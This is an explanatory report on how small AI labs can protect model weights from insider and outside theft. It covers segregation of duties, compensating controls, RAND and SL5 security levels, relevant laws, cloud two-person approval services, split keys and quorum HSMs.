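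The lab can easily reword the control as "Somebody other than the requester and the executor must approve every checkpoint export before it happens." The guide recommends statements like this, which describe a process and always hold. It gives "Only correct changes may be deployed to production" as an example of a bad control, because correctness is not a process and nobody can audit it. "Only appropriate people may export checkpoints" would fail for the same reason.

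The guide also advises companies to review everyone's access each quarter and record what they find. A record of an error found and corrected is good evidence that someone checked. It is more worrying if an auditor finds an error more than a quarter old, because the company should have caught it in a review.

### Offices with one accountant

Small local governments have the same staffing problem when handling money, and state auditors have written detailed guidance on it. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019) addresses governments with fewer than 20 or even 10 employees. It lets each government choose its own controls but requires it to show that they are adequate. The same office's *Think you're too small to segregate duties?* (2021) describes a city with a mayor, a council, one public works employee and one accountant. The city can't divide the accounting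 duties among its staff, so the mayor, a qualified council member or a paid contractor has to oversee the accountant's work.

The 2019 guide shows how to divide each task between the accountant and the oversight person. The accountant collects payments and deposits them, and the oversight person compares the receipts with the bank statement. The accountant prepares checks, and the oversight person approves the invoices, then signs and mails the checks. The bank gives the oversight person direct online access or sends them the original statement, so the accountant cannot alter it first.

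Much of this oversight takes place before the money leaves, because the accountant cannot pay a false invoice unless someone else signs the check. A lab could copy this arrangement by having a director release each export that a researcher has prepared. It could also have the cloud provider send its log straight to the director, as the bank does with its statement. If the lab can manage only the second measure, it can detect theft but not prevent it.

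The guide still calls for an oversight person in offices with two or three employees, though it reports that with three, risks start to fall significantly and oversight can be less extensive. This matches the staffing count for exports, where only the access rules require a fourth person. The guide suggests that a board member with real computing expertise might manage the software permissions, because board members seldom take part in daily transactions. In a lab, such a board member could be the fourth person.

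The guide's self-assessment form covers what employees are able to do as well as what their jobs include. This test is harder for a lab to pass than for a city hall. The hypothetical lab of five might assign exports to one administrator, but this does not separate duties as long as all five researchers can read every checkpoint. Washington also advises governments to give employees the extra access they need to cover for a colleague only when that colleague is away.

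The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls* tells departments to treat compensating controls as a "last resort" and to separate duties whenever they have the staff. Its reasons are that these controls usually operate after the transaction, and that investigating and recovering a loss takes more work than preventing it. The university therefore expects a compensating control to do more than the control it replaces. Some of its small units have reconciled each other's accounts.

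Florida's objection is strongest against reviews done after the fact and weaker against arrangements like Washington's signed checks, which stop a payment in advance. It is especially important for checkpoints because a lab that discovers a theft can't recover the weights as a department might recover money. Swapping reviews with another lab would also show a possible competitor which checkpoints the lab exports and to whom.

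The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* sets a lower standard. A department with few staff can support separation if at least one other person reviews each transaction and keeps evidence of the review. This advice is practical, but a lab that follows it still has to consider who the reviewer is, because a founder who reviews their own export request provides no independent check. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* advises management to remain constantly aware that duties are concentrated in one person, even when good compensating controls are in place.

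*Addressing Internal Control Gaps* (Doyle, 2024) describes a local fire company that lost $100,000 to embezzlement. Its treasurer collected, recorded, managed and reported on the money, and for a long time nobody noticed the losses. Doyle, an accountant, believes that a third party who reviewed the bank reconciliations or credit card statements could have spotted the activity sooner. That is plausible, but it is a hindsight judgment about one organization. Surveys of investigated frauds, such as those by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, cover many more cases but can't give a fraud rate, because they leave out undiscovered frauds and organizations that had none. All of this evidence also concerns money rather than files such as model checkpoints.

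### What a substitute has to do

These texts share five tests, though they word them differently. The most basic is that the substitute must address the same risk as the control it replaces. The PCI Security Standards Council tells companies to start from the original requirement's purpose, then identify any extra risk that comes from not meeting it. Requiring approval is meant to stop someone from copying a checkpoint without another person's agreement. A backup can't replace that approval because it protects against deletion, not unauthorized copying.

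The reviewer must also be independent of the act under review. Washington's guide explains that an employee who never handles cash can report a missing deposit without incriminating themselves. A small lab can judge independence separately for each export, so a researcher who took no part in Tuesday's export can review it even if they requested a different one on Wednesday. The PCI Security Standards Council also bars auditors from assessing a control they helped to design, so a consultant who writes the lab's review procedure should not certify it.

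A thorough review can still come too late. COSO expects managers to read transaction reports on a "regular and timely basis", and PCI DSS does not let a company compensate for a task it failed to perform two quarters ago. A lab that exported checkpoints in March without reviewing its logs cannot justify those exports by starting reviews in October. Ideally, a substitute for approval operates before the export, while the lab can still prevent a theft.

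The reviewer has to document each log review, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether it happened. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if the documentation is incomplete. A useful record would give the reviewer's name, the period covered, the entries that had no matching approval and what the lab did about them.

Finally, the reviewer has to be competent. Under Washington's guide, the oversight person must understand the risks they are looking for and follow up on irregularities. A director with a finance background might read a bank statement well and still miss a cloud log entry recording a change to the access rules. This can be the hardest requirement for a lab to meet, because the people who understand the logs best are often the administrators whose actions the logs record.

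### A write-up for the lab of five

A lab can use the six fields of the PCI DSS worksheet for any rule it cannot meet. Suppose the lab of five adopts NIST's rule that the people who administer access should not administer audit functions. Each of its two administrators can change both the access rules for checkpoints and the settings of the access log. The lab's general rules already require a third researcher to compare the log with the approvals every Friday. The table gives a first draft of the lab's worksheet, with the objections an auditor would probably raise.

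| Field | The lab's draft | The auditor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Only two of the five researchers can administer the account, so each must be able to do the whole job. | Both are at work on most days. Why not split the powers on those days? |
| Compensating controls | A third researcher compares the log with the approvals every Friday. | The lab already requires this review, so it cannot count as compensation. |
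| Objective | The original rule keeps a reliable record of what administrators do. The review finds unapproved copies. | The review relies on a record that the administrators can still switch off. |
| Identified risk | An administrator could copy a checkpoint and hide it. | An intruder with an administrator's login could do the same. |
| Validation | The administrators confirmed that the log works. | The people under review tested the control themselves. |
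| Maintenance | The lab will look at the arrangement again next year. | Who reads the log when the reviewer is on leave, and who notices if nobody does? |

The most serious objection is to the constraint, because the lab has described an occasional problem as a permanent one. At the absence rate assumed earlier for exports, both administrators are present on about 90 percent of days. On those days, one can control the access rules and the other the log settings, which meets the requirement without a compensating control. The lab needs one only when one administrator has to cover for the other.

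A small lab can give one administrator control of access to the checkpoints and another control of the log. When one is away, the other temporarily receives both sets of powers, so that somebody can still shut out an intruder or repair the log. During that time, the cloud service copies every log entry, including changes to the access rules and to the log's own settings, to an outside director's account that neither administrator can open. By the end of the next working day, the director compares the copies with the approvals and with a short note from the administrator explaining each change. Without the notes, the director could see that a rule had changed but couldn't tell a repair from a theft.

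Someone other than the administrators should design the test. Without warning the director, the third researcher might arrange for an unapproved copy of a worthless file and a one-minute pause in logging, then record whether the director reports both. To keep the control working, the lab would name a deputy for the director and suspend exports whenever nobody has read the log entries on time.

An auditor could still ask why the lab does not train a third administrator. The lab might answer that needing cover on about one day in ten does not justify a permanent extra login that intruders could steal. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's approach, that is a better answer than lack of time, because the lab has weighed one risk against another, but the auditor might still reject it. The auditor could also question the director's competence until the director has passed the test.

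The auditor might also object that an administrator could steal a checkpoint in the afternoon and the director would only find out the next day. The original rule has the same weakness. Separating the access rules from the log settings ensures that a theft leaves a trace, but it does not stop whoever controls the access rules from copying the weights. The substitute provides a similar trace, so it compares reasonably well with the rule it replaces. The lab still has to reduce the residual risk of theft by an administrator with a different control or accept it in writing.

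## What AI security standards and laws ask of small labs

Accountants and auditors wrote their rules for organizations of every kind, and most of those rules make some allowance for a small staff. Security standards for AI developers are based on who might try to steal a model and what it would take to stop them, so a lab with five people has less room to argue that it is too small to comply.

### RAND's five levels

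*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level against each, from SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, then listed the measures a lab would need at each level. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

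| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Insiders | People with access to weights | Approval by more than one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | The lab trusts staff to keep sensitive files on its own systems | Relevant groups of employees | Not listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Left out of the threat model | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Not listed |
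| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider threat program | Fewer people, with no agreed number | Listed for sensitive interactions |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A more advanced program, with occasional integrity tests of staff | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone | As SL3 | As SL3 |

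The hypothetical lab of five could let everyone read every checkpoint and still satisfy SL2's rule on who has access, because its full development team is its whole staff. It would fail SL2 on other points until it recorded every sensitive interaction in a store that nobody can edit and stopped researchers from copying the weights into ordinary files. But it could reach SL2 without dividing any task between two people.

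RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A lab worried about its own staff, or about a thief using a researcher's login, therefore needs SL3, the first level at which multiparty authorization appears in RAND's overview tables. SL3 also includes an insider threat program, manual monitoring of sensitive interactions, and an elite, well-funded outside team to attack the lab's defenses. These additional measures cost a five-person lab nearly as much as a fifty-person lab.

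RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab cannot secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A lab of five people is already below that number. It has few logins to steal but also few people to check one another, so counting the people with access makes a small lab look safer than it is.

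RAND's SL3 also includes separation of duties by name, through another standard. One of its listed measures is to implement NIST SP 800-171, the rules for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, which require an organization to separate the duties of individuals. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services, which builds on the NIST baseline that contains AC-5, the separation-of-duties control.

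RAND offers the levels as voluntary guidance and accepts that a lab may reach similar goals by a slightly different route. The levels cover only theft of the weights, so a lab worried about tampering or accidental deletion needs other guidance.

### The SL5 draft

RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together AI companies, security researchers and data center operators, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group concedes that current best practice falls short and expects that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

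*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. These measures are meant for "covered models", which a lab designates when they pass its own capability thresholds. They are designed to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

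Under the draft, a lab requires dual authorization for the privileged commands it considers sensitive, especially operations on covered models and on the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people who authorize an operation on the weights must be a custodian, someone in the highest of five vetting tiers. The lab enforces dual authorization either with approval software or by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the rule matters more in private companies because they can't investigate their staff as a government can.

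A lab of five could meet this requirement if it had two custodians, so that one could cover for the other.

The physical rules require more people. Every computer and terminal on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, a hardened room without ordinary windows or wireless devices. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and only custodians may enter unescorted. A custodian must stay with anyone else who enters, including staff from the second-highest tier, and the lab must log everything the visitor does.

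The lab also assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians. All employees fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's form for security clearances. The lab also interviews employees in the top two levels and their references. It rescreens SenL-1 employees every 18 months and SenL-5 employees every 13 months. SenL-3 employees accept limits on outside jobs and report foreign contacts. SenL-4 employees also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the lab.

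Tiers are useful when most employees don't need the weights. In a lab of five, everyone trains the model, so most positions would belong near the top. Someone would also have to interview a close colleague's references and judge the answers. The draft's insider threat program coordinates information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security, and a lab of ten may have no full-time employee in any of these functions. Even for large labs, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be adequate without government help.

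Another rule allows systems with direct access to the weights to run only code that the lab has tested and signed, and bars researchers from writing code interactively there. This would change a small lab's daily work more than the approvals would, and would end the habit of fixing running experiments by hand. It would also largely prevent a researcher's own training job from copying the weights without an export request.

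### Custodians for one room

Thiergart and colleagues give no headcount, but some assumptions about shifts produce an estimate. Suppose a lab has one Red Zone and keeps two custodians in it day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so the zone needs 17,520 hours of custodian time. Suppose also that each custodian works 40 hours a week, or 2,080 hours a year, and loses 45 eight-hour days to vacation, public holidays, illness and training. That leaves 1,720 hours each:

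17,520 ÷ 1,720 ≈ 10.2

The lab therefore needs 11 custodians for a single room. It would need nine even if nobody took a day off. Adding a 15-minute handover at each change of an eight-hour shift raises the result to about 10.5, which still rounds up to 11.

Keeping two custodians on duty around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year, and a lab of ten has only 17,200 even if every employee is a custodian. Overtime could cover the 320-hour shortfall, and custodians could do research at the terminals while on duty. But the whole company would then work in pairs around the clock and rarely meet, with nobody left to work outside the room. All ten would also hold the highest level of access, which defeats the purpose of having access tiers.

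The estimate depends mostly on whether the room must be staffed continuously. If the lab may leave the machines running unattended in a locked room, and opens it only for a 40-hour week, it needs 4,160 hours of custodian time a year, which three people can provide. It is unclear from the draft whether an empty, locked room complies. Even if it does, the other seven employees would need an escort to work at any terminal on the protected network, and a hardware fault at night would have to wait until two custodians came in.

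### The law as it stands

The laws that deal directly with the theft of model weights set thresholds that most small labs don't reach. The European Union's AI Act requires cybersecurity for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying it.

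Companies can follow the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs it sets a security goal naming the attackers, including insiders, that it intends to withstand. The company keeps a register of everywhere it stores unreleased weights, authorizes only the people and software that need access, and reviews that access at least every six months. It also runs background checks on people who could obtain the weights. These measures limit and check access, but none divides a task between two people.

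The Code lets any signatory, including a small lab, replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because of how the organization works. This is essentially what auditors call a compensating control. The Code also supports simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including lighter reporting and assistance from the EU's AI Office. These companies must still meet the security commitment, except for models less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. That exemption applies regardless of company size.

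California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its fuller duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds for its main duties. Neither law mentions separation of duties, and a company can choose its own controls as long as it describes them.

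Arcee falls well below all of these thresholds. Engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters a model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. Trinity Large uses about 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 13 percent of the European threshold and just over 1 percent of the American one.

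A lab with few employees could still reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations if it had enough money. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that much computation would cost about $140 million, which a ten-person lab with no revenue could raise from investors. In California, such a lab would have to publish a report on the model at release and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to explain how it guards the weights, because that requirement applies only above a certain revenue. A small lab owned by a large group would have to explain this, since its affiliates' revenue counts too.

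### Danger or size

Whether small labs should get easier rules is disputed. The case for ignoring size starts from the premise that a thief's ability to use a stolen model doesn't depend on how many people trained it, which is hard to dispute. RAND notes that a thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

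The next premise, which is weaker, is that somebody can tell how dangerous a model is. RAND describes the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a nascent field, and lawmakers have used computation as a proxy for danger. That proxy fails if small labs learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the fiftyfold saving that Magic claims held at larger scales, a lab could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with 2 × 10²³ and stay far below the threshold for the European presumption. This possibility is a reason to judge a model by what it can do.

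On this view, equally dangerous models need equal protection. That follows if attackers are as likely to target small labs as large ones. Attackers may not have heard of a small lab, but they would face fewer defenses there, and the lab can't count on staying obscure once it announces a strong model.

People who want lighter rules for small firms reply that some duties cost the same at any size, and that such costs keep small firms out of the market. The custodian estimate supports the first point, since 11 people are 1.1 percent of a company of 1,000 but more than the entire staff of a lab of ten. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study that examined security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on 17 interviews. They warn that overly strict standards could favor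 companies with ample resources, weaken competition and give an advantage to foreign rivals under looser rules.

Mitch and colleagues treat the barrier to small firms as a risk to weigh, and they give no estimate in their summary of how many firms security rules have kept out. They also give reasons to distrust leaving security to the labs. Labs in a race may think security slows them down, particularly if they believe competitors are neglecting it. Of the four approaches they compare, binding government standards achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden. Voluntary cooperation between government and industry imposes no burden, but it protects only some areas at the companies that take part.

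Their proposed remedy is proportionality, which means fitting the requirements to a company's level of risk and its operational capacity. For most companies, both factors support similar requirements, since a small firm usually does less harm when it fails. The exception is a small lab with a dangerous model, which poses enough risk to justify strict rules but has little capacity to meet them. The principle doesn't determine which factor should prevail. Mitch and colleagues leave this decision to policymakers, based on how dangerous they think frontier AI is. If it could cause a catastrophe comparable to those that nuclear regulators try to prevent, strict rules may be justified whatever they cost the industry.

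The two sides are closer on export approval than on continuous staffing. Having a second person approve an export takes two people a few minutes, which any lab with more than one person can manage, so the argument about barriers is a weak reason to waive the requirement. Continuous staffing by custodians could put a small lab out of business. A regulator could reasonably require export approval everywhere but let small labs meet the staffing rule's objective by other means, as the EU Code does with its listed measures. Governments could also pay part of the fixed cost. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting programs and to government teams that test defenses by attacking them. If no substitute works and the model is dangerous enough, the lab may have to rent a secure facility or not train the model.

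### Broad access in a large company

Headcount alone does not explain weak separation of duties. In 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that internal access was broad. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

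OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. The staff accounts are therefore not evidence about who could copy a checkpoint. They also come from unnamed people, and some describe past practice.

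A company can apparently have enough staff to divide duties and still give many of them broad access. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed competition in a public post, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A five-person lab faces the same pressure, and hiring more people would not remove it.

A larger company can assign more people to security when it decides to improve it. A source told Reuters that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. A quarter of a five-person lab is about one person, who would probably be one of the two administrators.

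## Two-person approval with few people

Two-person approval, the technical block that NIST calls dual authorization, is one of the few strict measures against theft that a lab of two people can use. A rule that researchers should ask a colleague before copying a checkpoint is weaker, because a thief using a researcher's login won't ask. The requester must not be able to remove the block alone.

### From request to record

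Suppose Ines wants to send a checkpoint to an outside tester. She files a request that names the checkpoint, the recipient, the purpose and the date access should end. The approval system holds the action and notifies her colleagues. Jonas reads the request and agrees. The system then carries out the action he approved, unless the approval has expired, and records who asked, who agreed and what happened.

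An approval should cover a single action, because otherwise Ines, or anyone with her login, could swap in a different file after Jonas agreed. It should also expire, so that an intruder who takes over her account in June can't use an approval left over from March.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a service that works this way for a small set of actions. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the service puts the operation on hold and emails the approvers. They can see who made the request, when, and from which account and region, along with any comments the requester added. Once enough approvers agree, the service runs the operation with the requester's permissions, provided the requester still has them. Approvers have 24 hours to respond, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, and not responding counts as refusing.

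With automatic execution, a colleague who would have noticed a wrong address may not read the request until after the copy has been sent. In AWS's example of five approvers and a threshold of three, the third approval triggers the operation even if the other two people haven't opened their email. In the service described in Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, one denial ends the request, but only if it arrives before the last required approval. AWS doesn't email approvers about the result, so whoever reconciles approvals with the log has to look it up.

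The system must also verify each approver's identity. In February 2026, AWS (2026) announced that it would email each approver a six-digit code when they vote. The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. The code proves that the voter can read the approver's mailbox. If the same company login opens both the mailbox and the approval page, someone who steals that login can pass both checks, so a lab should require approvers to log in with a physical security key.

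### Approving an action or a role

Google's Privileged Access Manager gives a person an extra role for a limited time, as Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* explains. The approver therefore agrees to a role and a duration, and the requester decides how to use the role during that time.

In an example from Google's documentation, a requester asks for one hour as a storage administrator to rename a file. The approver refuses because somebody has already fixed the underlying problem. But approval would have allowed much more than renaming a file. Over a 10-gigabit connection, an hour is long enough to copy a checkpoint the size of Trinity Large's five times.

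Google lets administrators limit the role to part of the storage, and lets requesters ask for less than the full role or give it up early. A lab could put the checkpoint it wants to export in a separate project and grant read access to that project for 30 minutes. The researcher could not then use the approval to take other checkpoints, but could still send the approved one to the wrong place. To control the destination, the lab needs a program that makes the copy instead of the researcher.

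Google doesn't let people approve their own requests, and a request for immediate access expires if no one answers it within 24 hours. Microsoft's equivalent service has the same two rules, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* and *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*.

Two-person approval doesn't protect checkpoints if the requester already has standing access to them. A lab that buys an approval service must also remove researchers' existing permission to copy files out, or they can bypass the approval step.

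Administrators are harder to constrain. Google's service grants a role temporarily by adding an entry to the ordinary list of who holds which role, then removing it later. Anyone who can edit that list directly can take the role without a request. In the hypothetical lab of five, two people can edit it. The lab therefore needs to require approval for changes to the access rules as well as for exports.

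In AWS, an administrator can ask to change an approval team's members or the number of approvals required, but the change takes effect only if the existing team approves it. Cohesity's *NetBackup operations that need multiperson authorization* lists similar protections in a backup product, where changing any approval setting or adding an exempted user requires approval. A lab should check for such exemptions whenever it reviews access, because a single exempt account can bypass the rule.

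### Splitting a key

An approval service depends on the people who administer it. A lab can reduce that dependence by encrypting a checkpoint and splitting the key so that no one person can decrypt the file alone. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing.

Take a scheme with three shares, any two of which recover the secret. The lab represents the secret key as a number, say 42, and picks a second number at random, say 17. It then computes three shares from a straight line:

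share(x) = 42 + 17x

Ines gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 59. Jonas gets its height at x = 2, which is 76, and Karim gets its height at x = 3, which is 93. Two points determine a straight line, so any two of the three people can work out its height at x = 0, which is 42. Jonas and Karim, for example, see that the line rises by 17 between their points, so they subtract 17 twice from Jonas's 76 to get 42.

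Ines has only one point, and a line through one point can have any slope. The secret could be 42 with a slope of 17, or 10 with a slope of 49. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, as a clock wraps around at twelve. Every possible secret then fits Ines's share equally well, so she learns nothing about the secret from it. A scheme that requires three shares uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

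The third share protects the lab against loss. Suppose each share, independently of the others, has a 1 percent chance per year of being lost and a separate 1 percent chance of being stolen. The table shows the chance of each bad outcome.

| Scheme | The lab loses the secret | A thief gets the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Two shares, both needed | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

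Adding a share triples the risk of theft but cuts the risk of loss by a factor of more than 60. This is a good tradeoff for a lab whose only backup is encrypted with that key.

Two founders need a third person to hold the third share if they are to get the benefit. If they keep that share in a safe that either of them can open alone, each founder effectively holds two shares and can recover the key without the other. A safe that opens only for both of them is useless when one has lost a share and left.

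Microsoft uses Shamir's scheme to protect the recovery data of its managed hardware security modules. A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys and uses them internally, so programs can ask it to decrypt something without seeing the key. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* requires the customer to create at least three key pairs and choose how many are needed for recovery. Microsoft's command-line reference, *az keyvault security-domain*, gives an example in which two of three keys are enough. Microsoft says no one person should have access to all the keys, and recommends keeping them offline, in safes in different places.

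Microsoft also recommends reviewing the key holders every quarter and whenever one leaves. It treats lost recovery data as compromised, because whoever finds it might build a copy of the module and use it to decrypt the customer's data. The customer then has to decrypt everything and encrypt it again under a new module. Reading a hundred 800-gigabyte checkpoints once over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 18 hours.

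When two holders combine their shares of a split key, the computer they use has the whole key, and whoever controls that computer can keep a copy. The shares also don't record why the holders combined them or which file they meant to open. A split key therefore suits rare events, such as restoring a backup after a disaster. An approval service is better for a monthly export because it never hands over a reusable secret and it keeps a record.

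### What a quorum of key administrators controls

Cloud providers also sell HSMs that carry out certain commands only when a quorum (a required number of people from a named group) approves. These HSMs often still let one person decrypt a checkpoint.

Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a process in which an administrator proposes an operation, the required number of administrators each approve it with a digital signature, and somebody executes it. The proposal expires after 24 hours. Google recommends splitting the permissions to propose, approve and execute between at least two people, so that nobody has all three.

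This quorum governs administrative actions, namely disabling or deleting the module and replacing an administrator's key. Developers can create and use encryption keys without it, so a researcher whose account has permission to decrypt a checkpoint can do so alone. The quorum protects checkpoints more against sabotage and accidents than against theft, because it prevents one person from deleting the module, which would destroy every key created in it and make the files encrypted with those keys unreadable.

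AWS's CloudHSM service offers finer control. *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* explains that a customer can set a quorum for an individual key. The quorum can cover operations that include signing, sharing the key with another user, and wrapping, which means encrypting a key so that it can leave the module. AWS's published list of these operations doesn't include ordinary decryption, so a lab could stop one person from taking the key away but not from using it to decrypt data.

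Securosys, which also makes HSMs, lets customers attach conditions to any use of a key, including decryption, but if the customer leaves a rule empty, the module performs the operation without conditions. Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy* describes a product that can block a key from being exported until a set number of approvers agree.

| Product | What an approval releases | Smallest arrangement | What one person can still do |
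|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Multi-party approval | One operation from a fixed list | Three approvers, two approvals | Copy or delete ordinary files, if their permissions allow it |
| Google Cloud, Privileged Access Manager | A role for a limited time | One approver | Anything the role allows until it ends |
| Google Cloud, Single-tenant Cloud HSM | One administrative operation on the module | Three administrators, two approvals | Create and use keys |
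| AWS, CloudHSM | One operation with a key, such as wrapping | Set for each key | Decrypt with the key, if their permissions allow it |
| Microsoft, Managed HSM | Recovery of the module's contents | Three key pairs, two needed | Nothing towards recovery |

The minimums in the table come partly from AWS's *Create an approval team* and Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*. Google also requires the number of approvals to be lower than the number of administrators. The customer cannot change that number of approvals after setting up the module, so a lab that chooses two approvals when it has three people will still need only two when it has thirty.

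### Which checkpoint actions need approval

Two-person approval is worth the trouble for four kinds of action. Exporting a checkpoint is the most obvious, because nobody can reverse it. Releasing a key is a close second, since a thief who has an encrypted checkpoint needs only the key to read it. Deletion qualifies when it includes the backups. Changes to the access rules or approval settings also qualify, because they can make the other three actions possible.

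Off-the-shelf services cover only some of these actions. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations that its service can block, all of which belong to two products, one for backups and one for payment keys. A lab cannot use the service to block an ordinary copy from AWS storage, but it can keep backups of its checkpoints in a special vault and require a team's approval before anyone gains access to restore them. AWS designed this option for customers who suspect that an attacker has taken over their main account.

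Cohesity's list of actions that need approval is a useful model for controlling deletion. It covers deleting a backup, changing its expiry date and removing the lock that keeps it from being altered. The expiry date is easy to overlook, but anyone who can set it to tomorrow can make the software delete the backup without approval.

Requiring two-person approval every time a job reads a checkpoint for training or testing would slow a small lab down. If five researchers each start ten such jobs a day, they make 50 requests. At five minutes each, answering them takes over four hours, and the researchers lose more time waiting.

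Training runs also crash at night, and the training program has to read the latest checkpoint to resume. Suppose a run on 2,048 chips, as many as Arcee used for Trinity Large, stops at midnight and nobody approves the read until 8 a.m. At $2 per chip-hour, the lab pays about $33,000 for idle machines. AWS advises against using its multi-party approval for operations that cannot wait.

If reads need no approval, a researcher's own training code can still copy the weights, as described earlier. Requiring approval for each read would not prevent this, because the approver would see a normal request to start a job. The lab can instead block the copy at the network connection out of the training machines. Opening a new connection requires a rule change, which is rare enough for a person to approve.

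### Finding an approver

A lab of two has only one possible approver for each request. Suppose each colleague is reachable within the time limit with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In a lab of n people the requester has n − 1 colleagues, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.2ⁿ⁻¹

The table gives the results, along with the chance of finding two approvers for a lab that wants a second approval.

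| People in the lab | At least one approver | At least two approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | Impossible |
| 3 | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.84% | 97.28% |

Adding a third person makes the biggest difference. A lab of two fails to find an approver for one request in five, and a lab of three for one in 25. With five people, an approver is in theory almost always available. A lab of four that requires two approvals fails more often than a lab of three that requires one, so adding one person doesn't make up for requiring a second approval. AWS's minimum of three approvers also means the lab needs at least four people if the requester has no vote.

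These figures are too high because colleagues are often away at the same time, such as at a conference or on a public holiday. Suppose that nobody is reachable on 5 percent of days, and that each colleague is reachable 80 percent of the time overall. A lab of five then finds an approver about 94.9 percent of the time instead of 99.84 percent, and hiring more people cannot raise the figure above 95 percent. A longer time limit can help, and so can requesting approval early. Google lets people request access up to seven days in advance, so a researcher who knows that a tester expects the checkpoint on Monday can get approval on Thursday.

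Approvers also stop responding without anyone noticing. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test approvals, in which an administrator starts a harmless request and sees who answers. AWS recommends running these tests every 90 days. It calls approvers inactive if they have ignored two or more requests or can no longer log in.

When approval requires a quorum of key holders, losing contact with one colleague can lock a lab out permanently. Fortanix warns that a customer with too few remaining approvers may lose administrative control for good. Google gives a similar warning for its modules and advises customers to register a spare key. AWS suggests having at least two more administrators than the quorum needs. That means four people for a quorum of two, so a lab of three cannot follow the advice. It can register a spare key, but only if the person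 guarding it doesn't already hold another key.

### One compromised person or two

The case for a second person rests on a simple calculation. Call a person compromised if an intruder controls their login or if they have decided to steal the weights themselves. Suppose each of five people has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is

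1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

and the chance that at least two are is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.1%

The lab is exposed in about one year in 20 if any one of the five can export a checkpoint alone, and in about one year in 1,000 if an export takes two of them. The second figure is a little high for stolen logins, because an intruder needs two working logins at the same time and the lab may discover the first theft before the second happens.

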